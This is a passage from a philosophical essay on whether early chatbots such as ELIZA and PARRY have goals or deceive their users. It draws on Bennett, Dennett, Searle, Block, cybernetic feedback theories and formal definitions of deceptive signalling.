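Bennett also uses the unity condition to decide which goal to attribute. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb a tree. The monkey may have wanted them to believe that a leopard was near, or it may only have wanted them to climb. To support the richer description, we need a range of cases in which the monkey's behaviour is always likely to make the others think there is a leopard, but not always likely to make them climb. Since monkeys can't tell us what they think, Bennett looks at what they do. They might respond to news of a leopard by climbing, hiding or keeping away from the water. If the monkey cries out whenever any of these responses is possible, the only thing the cases share is that its companions can act in a way appropriate to a nearby leopard.

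The claim that ELIZA wants the user to believe it is listening has the same structure. A more modest rival is that ELIZA only wants the user to type another line. To choose between them, we need inputs for which the two goals call for different replies:

- **"What did I just tell you?"** A program that wanted to seem attentive would repeat something. DOCTOR prints WHY DO YOU ASK, which invites another line but gives the user a reason to doubt that it was listening.
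- **"Please just listen."** The sentence has no keyword, so DOCTOR prints whichever stock remark comes next. PLEASE GO ON would suit the request. DO YOU FEEL STRONGLY ABOUT DISCUSSING SUCH THINGS would not. Printing nothing might be best of all, but DOCTOR can't do that.

The best evidence for the richer goal is that the program returns to the boyfriend, which makes it seem attentive. But it would have given that reply at the same moment however confident the user was that someone was listening. None of DOCTOR's replies are grouped by their tendency to make people feel heard. The case for the modest goal is little stronger, given what happens when the user says goodbye.

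DOCTOR's users easily pass Bennett's test. Someone who believes that DOCTOR is listening may type more, confide a secret or leave in a better mood, and only the belief connects these responses. DOCTOR's own behavior lacks the variety that justifies talk of beliefs.

### Borrowed purposes

John Searle rejected the argument from usefulness for a different reason. He thought any purposes a program has belong to the people who made it or use it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers might be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. He said the argument applied to ELIZA and to any other program meant to simulate the mind. He explained that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because "our tools are extensions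 of our purposes", and he regarded such remarks as metaphors that prove nothing.

This draws on the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being *about* something, as a belief can be about Paris or a desire about a diamond. A printed sentence about Napoleon is about him only because people use those words to talk about him, so its intentionality is derived. Searle holds that people's thoughts have intentionality of their own, and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he described the meaning of language as grounded in the "more biologically basic" intentionality of the mind.

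Dennett thought that *all* intentionality was derived, including ours. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state that we might describe as recognising a quarter. If a Panamanian quarter-balboa puts it into the same state, it has made a mistake. The two coins have the same weight and size, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If someone then ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, that state becomes correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and a mistake when a quarter does. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but people have selected it to do a different job.

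Whether one of ELIZA's replies is a mistake depends on what the program is for. If the DOCTOR script is meant to imitate a therapist, a sympathetic reply to someone who is not unhappy is a mistake. If Shrager is right that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people misinterpret machines, the same reply is useful material for that study. We could not tell which description is correct by examining the code.

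Dennett then applied this to people. A shopping list on paper has derived intentionality, and he held that a list stored in the brain has the same status. The only difference is that natural selection, rather than a shopkeeper or an engineer, gave our internal states their functions.

Bennett doubted that an animal's errors count as mistakes only if a designer or natural selection makes them so. People attributed beliefs and wants to each other for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution, and we can identify an animal's mistakes without knowing its history. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes catches bits of bark that look like flies. If it has other ways of catching flies but ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have good reason to say that it wanted a fly and mistook the bark for one. The drinks machine does too little to provide such evidence. For Bennett, this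 shows only that the machine makes no mistakes of its own. It doesn't follow that complex animals need a designer or natural selection to make mistakes.

Bennett seems right here, and his reply also limits what we can learn about ELIZA from Searle's distinction. If every program's purposes are borrowed, that fact can't distinguish ELIZA from a far more capable program, or from us if Dennett is right that ours are borrowed too. Bennett's test can, because it depends on how the system behaves across different situations. DOCTOR has no second way of responding to unhappiness, so we can't say, without consulting Weizenbaum, that it misjudged the user who was "not unhappy".

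### Block's machine

A test based on behaviour may still miss something. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would behave perfectly but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block's programmers start with all the strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep each one that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one, and prints the second sentence of that string. After the interrogator's next line, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this for an hour, replying sensibly to whatever the interrogator types.

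Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability. But Block thought a programmed machine could have an intelligence of its own if its makers had equipped it with general methods for learning and solving problems.

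His subject was intelligence, but the example also casts doubt on the premise that useful attributions of goals are always true. If Aunt Bertha would want to finish the silly test and go home, we could predict the machine's replies for a full hour, on every topic, by attributing that desire to it. The machine might even satisfy Bennett's unity condition, since her wish to leave would be the only thing its complaints, hints and excuses had in common. Yet the machine only finds strings and prints them, and it seems wrong to say that it wants to go home.

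An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, which by his own rough estimate would need 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is fair, and the same reply applies to the claim that goals are nothing more than useful attributions, since that is a claim about what goals are. The objection has more force for machines that people can actually build. No real program could succeed this widely by looking up whole conversations, so wide success is good evidence of some richer organisation inside. But then the usefulness of attributing goals to a program is only evidence that it has them, while the organisation is part of what it means to have them.

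Block called ELIZA "totally without intelligence", though it isn't quite a small version of his imagined machine, which stores whole conversations. ELIZA stores templates and fills them with the user's words. This lets it answer sentences nobody anticipated, but it also causes some of its answers to make no sense.

### Stich's criticism and Dennett's reply

Stich thought that Dennett's account didn't even fit people. An intentional system in Dennett's sense believes and wants what it ought to, but people forget things, reason badly and want what harms them. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. It is hard to explain his mistake this way on Dennett's theory, because intentional description no longer applies where reasoning lapses. Stich also doubted that there are facts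 about what a creature ought to believe, such as whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food.

He proposed that we compare others with ourselves instead of with an ideal. On his account, a belief is an internal state that helps cause behaviour, and we describe it by saying what would lead us to say the same thing. We can understand the boy because we make mistakes like his. DOCTOR's mistakes are less familiar. A person might miss one "not", but would not treat "Sorry" and "I am sorry" as unrelated remarks. We also know all of DOCTOR's internal states, and none of them functions as a belief about how the user feels.

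Stich's sharpest objection uses one of Dennett's own examples. Dennett had admitted that we would have to think again about some "people" if we discovered that they were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich pointed out that we could still predict the puppets' behavior just as well from the intentional stance. If having beliefs and desires were only a matter of being predictable in this way, the discovery should make no difference.

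Critics have also accused Dennett of making goals subjective. *The Intentional Stance*, an introductory text from the Cogsweb Project, presents his view as implying that we would lose nothing by supposing that neither machines nor people have real intentionality. Dennett (1991) gave his fullest answer to this kind of charge in *Real Patterns*.

Dennett begins with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few specks out of place, a much shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. As the specks increase, the list grows until the message is no shorter than the full listing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it all, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Different observers may notice different patterns, but whether a description is shorter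 than the full listing is a matter of fact.

He then applies the rule to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, a pattern of about ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. Anyone could predict its future perfectly by applying the game's own rule to each cell, over and over. Someone who recognised the chess player could instead work out a good move and use it to predict, with a small risk of error, what a vast number of cells would do. Dennett considers the pattern of beliefs and desires in human behaviour real in the same way. He notes that nobody gets rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see, "only by selling the patterns to others".

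This partly answers the charge that goals exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett allowed that two people could interpret a woman called Ella differently and both make many good predictions, even if only one of them foresaw her suicide. No deeper fact would then show whose account of her beliefs was true. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves, and proposes a stricter rule under which a system contains a pattern to the extent that a short program could interpret the system as having it.

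Dennett's test is also too generous to settle what ELIZA wants. Suppose someone has to send a friend an exact record of a very long session with DOCTOR. The shortest way is to send the program, the script and the user's lines, and let the friend regenerate the replies. Adding that DOCTOR wants the user to keep talking would not shorten the message. If a rough summary is enough, "it asks what a therapist would ask" shortens the message a lot, so DOCTOR's replies do have a real pattern. But bars of black dots are a real pattern too, and they don't want anything. Dennett's rule explains what makes a pattern real, and we still need something like Bennett's to decide when a pattern is evidence of wanting.

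### PARRY, a program with fear and anger

PARRY is a harder case than ELIZA because it had internal variables that its makers named after emotions. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built it in 1971 to simulate a patient with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked and how they tested it.

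PARRY searched each line from the interviewer for words and phrases that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolence meant either mental harm, such as insults or suggestions that the patient belonged in hospital, or physical threats, such as mentions of electric shocks or questions about whether the Mafia knew where he was. The program then adjusted three numbers, called *anger*, *fear* and *mistrust*. Mental harm raised anger, physical threats raised fear, and mistrust depended on both. Benevolent and neutral lines lowered all three.

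PARRY's reply depended on the type of input, the present and earlier topics, and the levels of its anger, fear and mistrust variables. It picked whole sentences from prepared lists. If the interviewer insulted it when anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, it chose from a list of counter-attacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" A strong version of the program expressed delusions about the Mafia, and its variables rose more sharply than those of a weak version, which only hinted at suspicion.

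Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of them was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a program, and asked them to identify it. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right. They repeated the test with 100 members of a computing society, and 32 of the 67 who answered were right. Both results are close to what guessing would produce, although with 41 answers the psychiatrists' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

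This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The judges could only read interviews conducted by others, and the interviewers had no reason to ask trick questions. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing themselves. Paranoia can also hide a program's failure to understand a question. In one transcript, the psychiatrist asks how PARRY likes the hospital, and it replies that it doesn't communicate very much with others, which could pass for a suspicious patient's evasion. Even if judges can't tell the program from a patient, that doesn't show whether the program has the patient's fears.

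PARRY comes closer than ELIZA to meeting the unity condition. Differently worded insults and threats raise the same few variables, which then affect PARRY's replies on other subjects. DOCTOR has no variable that an insult could raise. If an interviewer threatens PARRY and then asks a harmless question, the description "it is frightened and wants to protect itself" predicts a more guarded answer than PARRY would have given before the threat. A rule linking single inputs to single outputs would not predict this change.

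PARRY and the interviewer also form a feedback loop. Colby and Hilf say that PARRY's strategies were meant to reduce malevolence, through retaliation or withdrawal, and to encourage benevolence. If a counter-attack makes the interviewer apologise, PARRY's anger falls and its hostility fades, but if it provokes another insult, the anger rises. Bennett thought that a thermostat has the basic structure of a goal, because it does one thing in order to bring about another, while a drinks machine lacks even that, because it does nothing to bring in coins. By that comparison, PARRY belongs with the thermostat, and ELIZA is nearer the drinks machine. The questions in ELIZA's DOCTOR script do get users to type more, but the program would ask them in the same way if they didn't have that effect.

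The case for PARRY is weakened by the fact that its "threats" are united only by matching patterns on its lists, much as a list of sad words unites the inputs that get DOCTOR's sympathy. A frightened person can recognise a threat in words they have never heard before, but PARRY's rules would treat a threat in unlisted words as neutral and *lower* its fear. Naming the variable "fear" doesn't unite the inputs either, since the program would run identically if Colby had called it X. By the unity condition, PARRY therefore has something slightly more like a goal than ELIZA has, but still much less like one than Bennett's hungry animal has.

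PARRY also never learned which of its strategies worked. Its variables tracked whether an interviewer had become kinder or crueller, but not which of PARRY's replies had caused the change, and every interview began from the same settings.

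## Goals as sensitivity to success

On one long-standing view, a system has a goal only if its results can correct its behaviour, and this matters more than how well the intentional stance predicts its replies. PARRY's anger fell when an interviewer apologised, so its later replies depended partly on how people had taken its earlier ones, but ELIZA has no mechanism of this kind.

### Steering by error

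During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this idea to say which machines have purposes. They defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun works equally well when fired at random, even if its owner may have a purpose. A torpedo that seeks its target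 is "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target ship steer it.

In negative feedback, a system's distance from its goal controls its behaviour, and the behaviour reduces that distance. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes a general scheme in which a comparator finds the difference between the system's state and the goal, then sends an error signal to a controller, which acts to correct the error. A thermostat works this way. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 degrees. Without this loop, the controller would get no signal showing whether it had succeeded.

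A system that responds to error signals can still fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. In both cases, the failing system is still responding to its error. DOCTOR receives no error signal when it gives an unconvincing reply. In this respect it is like the gun, because Weizenbaum or anyone else could use it for a purpose without it responding to error.

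Feedback may not be enough for a goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but leaves much of agency unexplained. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that having a target assigned by a designer is not the same as having a goal. On its account, the most primitive goal is to remain in existence, which a living organisation generates for itself. A thermostat would then have no goal of its own, since somebody else chose its target of 20 degrees. But these objections add requirements beyond feedback, so they don't support attributing goals to a program that lacks feedback.

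### Persistence and plasticity

The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for behavioural signs of a goal that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) adopts two signs from Nagel. *Persistence* is a tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is a tendency to find that course from different starting points.

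One example is a dung beetle carrying its ball away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle gets away wherever it starts from, climbing over stones or an experimenter's hand if necessary. It steers by polarised light in the sky, and when researchers used shields to block beetles' view overhead, the beetles could not find their way. A beetle that relied on a fixed series of footsteps could go permanently off course after one knock.

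A thermostat shows both persistence and plasticity. It brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and it gets there whether the room starts at 5 degrees or 15. To test ELIZA in the same way, we can suppose its goal is for the user to believe that someone is listening. If we told the user halfway through that she was typing to a program, a persistent system would do something that tended to restore her belief. If we started with one trusting user and one sceptic, a plastic system would treat them differently in ways that tended to convince both. DOCTOR does neither. Its replies may help sustain the user's belief, but it doesn't adjust them according to whether she holds it.

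Critics usually object that these tests are too easy to pass. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push and reaches it from any side, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, responds with a series of pendulums as counterexamples. One has a steel bob hanging above a magnet, so that two independent forces, gravity and magnetism, pull it back to the centre, but adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal.

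Nagel also suggested that in a goal-directed system the correction depends on how the parts fit together. A governor controls a steam engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that the marble, too, returns to the centre only while the bowl is intact. He concludes that Nagel's account leaves out value, because goal-directed behaviour has to be good for someone or something. Babcock and McShea instead accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, though it has little agency because it doesn't direct itself.

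In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks no definition based on observable behaviour has overcome such problems. Either goal-directed systems share some internal feature, such as a state that represents the goal, or people are projecting goals onto whatever reminds them of deliberate effort.

This dispute matters less for ELIZA than it might seem. The marble shows that something can pass the test without having a goal, but the argument that ELIZA has no goals requires only that anything with a goal must pass the test.

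### The argument about fooling users

The argument is short:

1. A system has a goal only if its behaviour depends on whether it is achieving that goal.
2. ELIZA's behaviour does not depend on whether it is fooling the user.
3. So fooling users is not one of ELIZA's goals.

In one sense, ELIZA's behaviour depends on whether it is fooling someone. People who believe they are talking to a therapist type different things from people who don't, and different inputs get different replies. This complicates the claim that ELIZA is insensitive to its own success, which seems easy to confirm from the code.

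Every system has to rely on some signal, and whether it is sensitive to success depends on how it responds to that signal. A thermostat's reading normally falls when the room cools, and its response to a lower reading tends to warm the room. If someone keeps its sensor cold with an ice pack, though, the heating stays on however hot the room gets. Similarly, two users who type the same lines to ELIZA get the same replies whatever they believe, so this limitation alone doesn't distinguish ELIZA from a thermostat. A user's doubts also show up in the text, as when someone types "You are a machine", but ELIZA's reply to that depends only on the word "machine".

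We should therefore read "depends" as requiring correction, meaning that when a system becomes less likely to reach its goal, it does something that tends to make success more likely again. The claim about ELIZA is true on that reading.

### Darts, missiles and wills

The claim that every goal requires behaviour to depend on success is harder to defend. Suppose a woman throws her only dart at a board and leaves the room before it lands. She was trying to hit the bullseye, but nothing she did depended on whether she hit it. Her aim did depend on where the board was, since she would have thrown further left if it had hung further left. The dart could not adjust to anything, and few people would say it had a goal.

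Rosenblueth and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". But they also described purposeful behaviour that receives no such signals once under way. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement, and someone can set a machine to hit a luminous object even if it cannot detect light.

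The snake aims its own strike, so if the frog moves beforehand, the snake will strike in a different direction. The machine is like an unguided missile. If the target moves before launch, the missile's direction changes only if its crew changes it. There is therefore a stronger case for saying that the snake has a goal than that the missile does, although neither can change course once the strike or launch has begun.

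Wills are a harder case. A woman who leaves her house to her niece can no longer respond to anything by the time the niece inherits it. Similarly, a man who gives money anonymously to a distant relief fund and never hears what became of it cannot respond to the result, though he is still alive. Both clearly have goals, but both would have acted differently with different information. The woman would have found another witness if a solicitor had told her that her will needed one, and the donor would have chosen another fund if he had read that this one was a fraud. The paper the will was written on would have stayed the same whatever the solicitor said.

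Okasha adds the case of a salmon swimming back to a home stream that has dried up. No signal can come from a stream that no longer exists, so he thinks feedback alone can't define a goal.

These cases call for a weaker requirement. A system has a goal only if something in it carries information about whether it is achieving the goal, or about what would achieve it, and the system would act differently, in ways that favour the goal, if that information were different. The dart thrower, the snake, the woman and the donor meet this requirement, and so does the salmon if, as Okasha suggests for such cases, something inside it represents the place it is trying to reach. The dart, the missile and the piece of paper don't meet it.

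Even a stubborn person passes the test of sensitivity to success. Suppose a man rings a bell to bring rain and ignores all evidence that it doesn't work. He still has a belief about what brings rain, and if he came to think that drums worked better, he would drum.

The DOCTOR script arguably contains information about what fools people, since Weizenbaum chose its templates partly to conceal misunderstandings. But ELIZA cannot revise this information, which reflects what someone knew beforehand, like a missile's heading set before launch. ELIZA also keeps no record of what the user believes, so it fails the weaker requirement as well.

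### Whether ELIZA aims to produce a reply

ELIZA might still have a simpler goal, such as producing a reply to every input. Goals of this kind are easy to invent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe a rock as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" can likewise be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. The paper argues that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

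Requiring sensitivity to success is a choice about how to use the word "goal", and people can use the word differently. One reason for the requirement is that it separates a working thermostat from one whose output doesn't depend on the temperature. It also excludes a rock, which behaves no differently when an observer has doubts.

ELIZA has one process that is sensitive to success, its search for a pattern that fits the input. If we delete a pattern from the script, the program will usually reach a reply by another route. Its next step depends on whether it has found a pattern that fits, so by this standard it may have the goal of finding one.

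ELIZA's goal of finding a matching pattern doesn't extend to answering the user. If the typewriter jams and prints nothing, ELIZA carries on as usual. Any program that searches a list until something matches, such as a spelling checker, has a goal in the same sense. We can accept that ELIZA has this goal without accepting anything its users believed about it, because whether a pattern matches doesn't depend on whether the user feels heard.

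### Three programs

To see what sensitivity to success would add, suppose that users see one of two opening lines. With opening X, 60% of them stay past ten turns, compared with 40% with opening Y.

- **Program A** is ELIZA, with X written into its script.
- **Program B** can use either opening and counts how long people stay. It keeps the results of the last 50 uses of each opening. In nine conversations out of ten it uses the opening with the better record, and in the tenth it tries the other.
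- **Program C** is a copy of B that someone froze after it had settled on X. It no longer counts anything and always uses X.

At first, A and C keep 60% of their users past ten turns. B keeps only 58% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40), because it tests the worse opening in a tenth of its conversations.

Now suppose users' tastes change and the two rates reverse. A and C fall to 40% and stay there. B falls to 42%, but each new result replaces an old one in its records. If the results follow the averages, after 50 more conversations (45 with X and 5 with Y) both openings will have a record of 42%. Soon afterwards Y overtakes X, B makes Y its usual opening, and its rate returns to about 58%. In practice, chance would make the change come a little earlier or later.

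| Program | Before the reversal | Just after | 100 conversations later | Usual opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ELIZA) | 60% | 40% | 40% | X throughout |
| B (keeps adjusting) | 58% | 42% | About 58% | X, then Y |
| C (frozen) | 60% | 40% | 40% | X throughout |

Someone judging by results alone would have ranked B last before the reversal. It was not clear that B was responding to success until what worked changed.

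Even B doesn't have the goal of fooling people. It measures how long users stay, and they might stay because they enjoy playing with a machine. If Y convinces more users that they are talking to a person, but these users leave sooner, B will select X. At most, its goal is to keep users talking past ten turns, even if its owner introduced the count as a rough measure of how many people it fools.

Biologists can separate goals from what usually comes with them in the same way. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators. Either way, the plankton respond to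 the light even when an experimenter has separated it from the benefit.

### Whether past tracking is enough

C uses X only because X once kept people talking, and this history arguably gives C the goal of keeping them talking now. But if someone deleted the unused parts of C, the remaining program would be identical to A, line by line. If C still had the goal and A lacked it, two identical programs would have different goals, and no future test could tell them apart.

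The psychologist Anthony Dickinson would call C's behaviour a habit. He proposed two tests for goal-directed action in animals, which Okasha describes. The first is whether the animal stops acting when it no longer wants the outcome. If a rat trained to press a lever for food keeps pressing after experimenters make the food unattractive, its pressing is habitual. The second is whether the animal can learn that a different action now produces the reward. C fails the second test, since it keeps using X after Y has become the better opening. B passes it, but the first test can't be applied to B, because B will always count long conversations as successes unless someone rewrites it. Okasha thinks the second test is too strict for animals, because a creature could act on simple beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what.

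Freezing a program doesn't always remove its sensitivity to success. AlphaGo, the go-playing program, includes a trained network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. *Agents and Devices* (2018) notes that this network is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" describes it much more simply than a list of its weights would. Without further training, a lost game won't change the network, but it can still respond when a game is going badly, because its next move depends on the position on the board. C has no comparable response, because it chooses its opening before the user has typed anything. If C asked livelier questions when a user's answers got shorter, it could track success within a conversation even though it never learned from one conversation to the next. The same distinction matters for language models trained on users' feedback and then frozen.

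### Functions without goals

C's history does give its opening a function. On Wright's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and if Z is a result of X's being there. C's opening is there because it kept people talking, and they kept talking as a result of its being there. Its function is therefore to keep people talking, even after the reversal, when it does this badly.

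Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied biological functions more closely to natural selection. On their accounts, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped past hearts to spread. This history explains why a heart can malfunction, and it excludes lucky side effects, such as noses holding up glasses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some later philosophers, including Justin Garson, extend the idea to things an organism retains within its lifetime because they worked. C's opening fits that extension well, since it survived a competition with Y. A's opening had no competitor, but it has a function in the more ordinary sense that Weizenbaum put it there for a purpose.

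Having a function is different from having a goal. Okasha observes that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but that it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Similarly, we can say that one of DOCTOR's templates is for drawing out the user without implying that anything in the program is trying to do so. A harmless insect's wasp-like stripes can also have the function of misleading birds without the insect aiming to do so.

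The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a system's history a larger role than the feedback view does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked whether the meaning of a system's own states explains what the system does. The bent metal strip in a thermostat controls the boiler because it indicates the temperature, but this explains the action of the engineer who connected it for that reason. When an animal learns, an internal state comes to control its movements because of what that state indicated in the animal's own past. For Dretske, the state's meaning then helps to explain the animal's behaviour.

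Dretske's view and the feedback view therefore rank simple machines differently. A thermostat passes the feedback test but has no reasons of its own by Dretske's standard. B is closer to his learning animal because it settled on X through its own conversations, although a programmer supplied the learning rule. C is harder to classify. If C is B with its counting switched off, it resembles an animal that learned a habit and can no longer learn. If C is a new copy, the relevant experiences were B's. ELIZA fails by either standard because it doesn't correct its behaviour and didn't learn it.

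### Where the tracking happens

Something usually tracks success even when the program doesn't. B tracks its own success while it runs, whereas C's success was tracked only during tuning. A person can also do the tracking. Suppose a clinic uses ELIZA, and every Friday its manager reads the week's conversations and changes the opening if too many people left early. The manager and the program together behave much like B, only more slowly, but the opening stays the same while the manager is on holiday.

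It would be a mistake to credit ELIZA with the goal in that case. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* calls this error a form of the "metonymic fallacy", treating goal-directedness as a property of a part when it belongs only to a larger whole. In Bedau's example, people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble becomes part of a goal-directed system that includes those people, but it rolls exactly as it did before.

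It can also be unclear whether a tuning process or the person who set it up is doing the tracking. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing discussed educating a machine by choosing its experiences. Turing thought that arranging these experiences so that the machine automatically developed into a form decided in advance would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". The outcome of B's tuning was not decided in advance, because the users' behaviour determined which opening B chose. If a programmer had already known that X was better and had selected the test users so that B would settle on it, the tuning would only have carried out the programmer's choice.

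If anyone tracked ELIZA's success, it was its author, Weizenbaum, rather than the program itself. His earlier paper, *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (1962), described a program that played gomoku, a board game resembling go, using a strategy he had devised. In a passage reprinted by Shrager, Weizenbaum says that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He proposes to measure the author's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. A program that fools 40% of observers for 10 minutes would score the same as one that fools 20% for 20 minutes.

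The remark was a jibe at artificial intelligence research, so we shouldn't take it as a statement of what Weizenbaum later wanted from ELIZA. But in the remark, both the aim and the success are the author's. The gomoku program had no information about its observers, so someone else would have had to question them and time how long they stayed fooled.

In his 1966 paper, which Shrager also quotes, Weizenbaum gives a similar role to an experimenter. He asks how someone would have to write the script to keep people believing for a long time that a human was answering, and how someone could systematically worsen ELIZA's performance to find the point at which people stop believing it. In both cases, the experimenter would have to measure users' belief and rewrite the script accordingly. ELIZA would follow either script without registering whether the experimenter was succeeding.

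## Deceiving without aiming to deceive

ELIZA's replies led some users to believe that a person had answered them. This could count as deception even if ELIZA has no goal of fooling anyone, since we say that a stick insect's shape deceives birds without supposing that the insect intends to deceive them. Whether ELIZA deceives its users depends on what deception requires besides a false belief.

### What turns a false belief into a deception

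On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means giving her a false belief on purpose. ELIZA's replies can give a user the false belief that a person is answering, but ELIZA doesn't do this on purpose, because it has no goal of fooling her.

Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this definition excludes much animal deception, because fireflies and butterflies have no intentions about what others believe. It also excludes messages that only shift someone's confidence, such as a big poker bet that makes an opponent doubtful enough to fold.

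The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore replaced both the false belief and the intention. On his definition, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and the sender systematically benefits from sending it, at the receiver's expense. He measured information by how far a signal changes the probability of some state of the world. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his formula for the information that a message *m* carries about a state *q*:

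I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q given m) / P(q)]

Suppose a user initially thinks they are equally likely to be talking to a person or a program, and ELIZA's replies raise the probability of a person to 80%. The replies carry log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, about a person being there, and log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.32 bits, about a program being there. Both probabilities have moved away from the truth, so the user has received misinformation.

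ELIZA doesn't meet Skyrms's other conditions. He decides whether a sender benefits by comparing its payoff with what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth. ELIZA has no interests, so it has no payoff to compare. We could treat Weizenbaum as the sender, but he gained nothing obvious from any one user's mistake. The user may not have lost anything either, and may have enjoyed the conversation.

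Fallis and Lewis still require that a deceptive signal benefit the sender, but not that it harm the receiver, because people often tell white lies for the listener's own good. In their view, the benefit matters because it explains why the misleading signal is not an accident. If misleading others benefits the sender, natural selection or a similar process will reinforce it. Nothing in ELIZA reinforces misleading replies, so it doesn't meet this condition either.

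Fallis and Lewis also correct Skyrms's account of misinformation. By Skyrms's rule, a signal is misinformation if it raises the probability of something false. Imagine a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over one cup and find it empty, the probability of each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is the wrong one, so the rule implies that you have received misinformation, although you only ruled out a false possibility. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. Suppose a user of ELIZA thinks it equally likely that she has reached a person, a program or a dead line. Any reply rules out the dead line and raises the probability of a person to 1/2, so Skyrms's rule would wrongly count the reply as misinformation.

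Artiga and Paternotte leave benefits out of their definition of deception. They define a state as deceptive if and only if its function is to cause misinformation, or to prevent someone from acquiring a particular piece of information, and it succeeds. As in Wright's definition, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, whether a designer intended that effect or natural selection favoured it.

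This definition separates deception from error without mentioning anyone's gain. If a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator, it misinforms the others, but such calls exist because they were correct often enough. The definition also covers cases where nobody knows who gained. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who had hurt his hand in a fight, limped only when his rival was around. Artiga and Paternotte think that if this made the rival hold back, it was deception whether or not holding back harmed the rival.

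### An orchid, a plover and a spider

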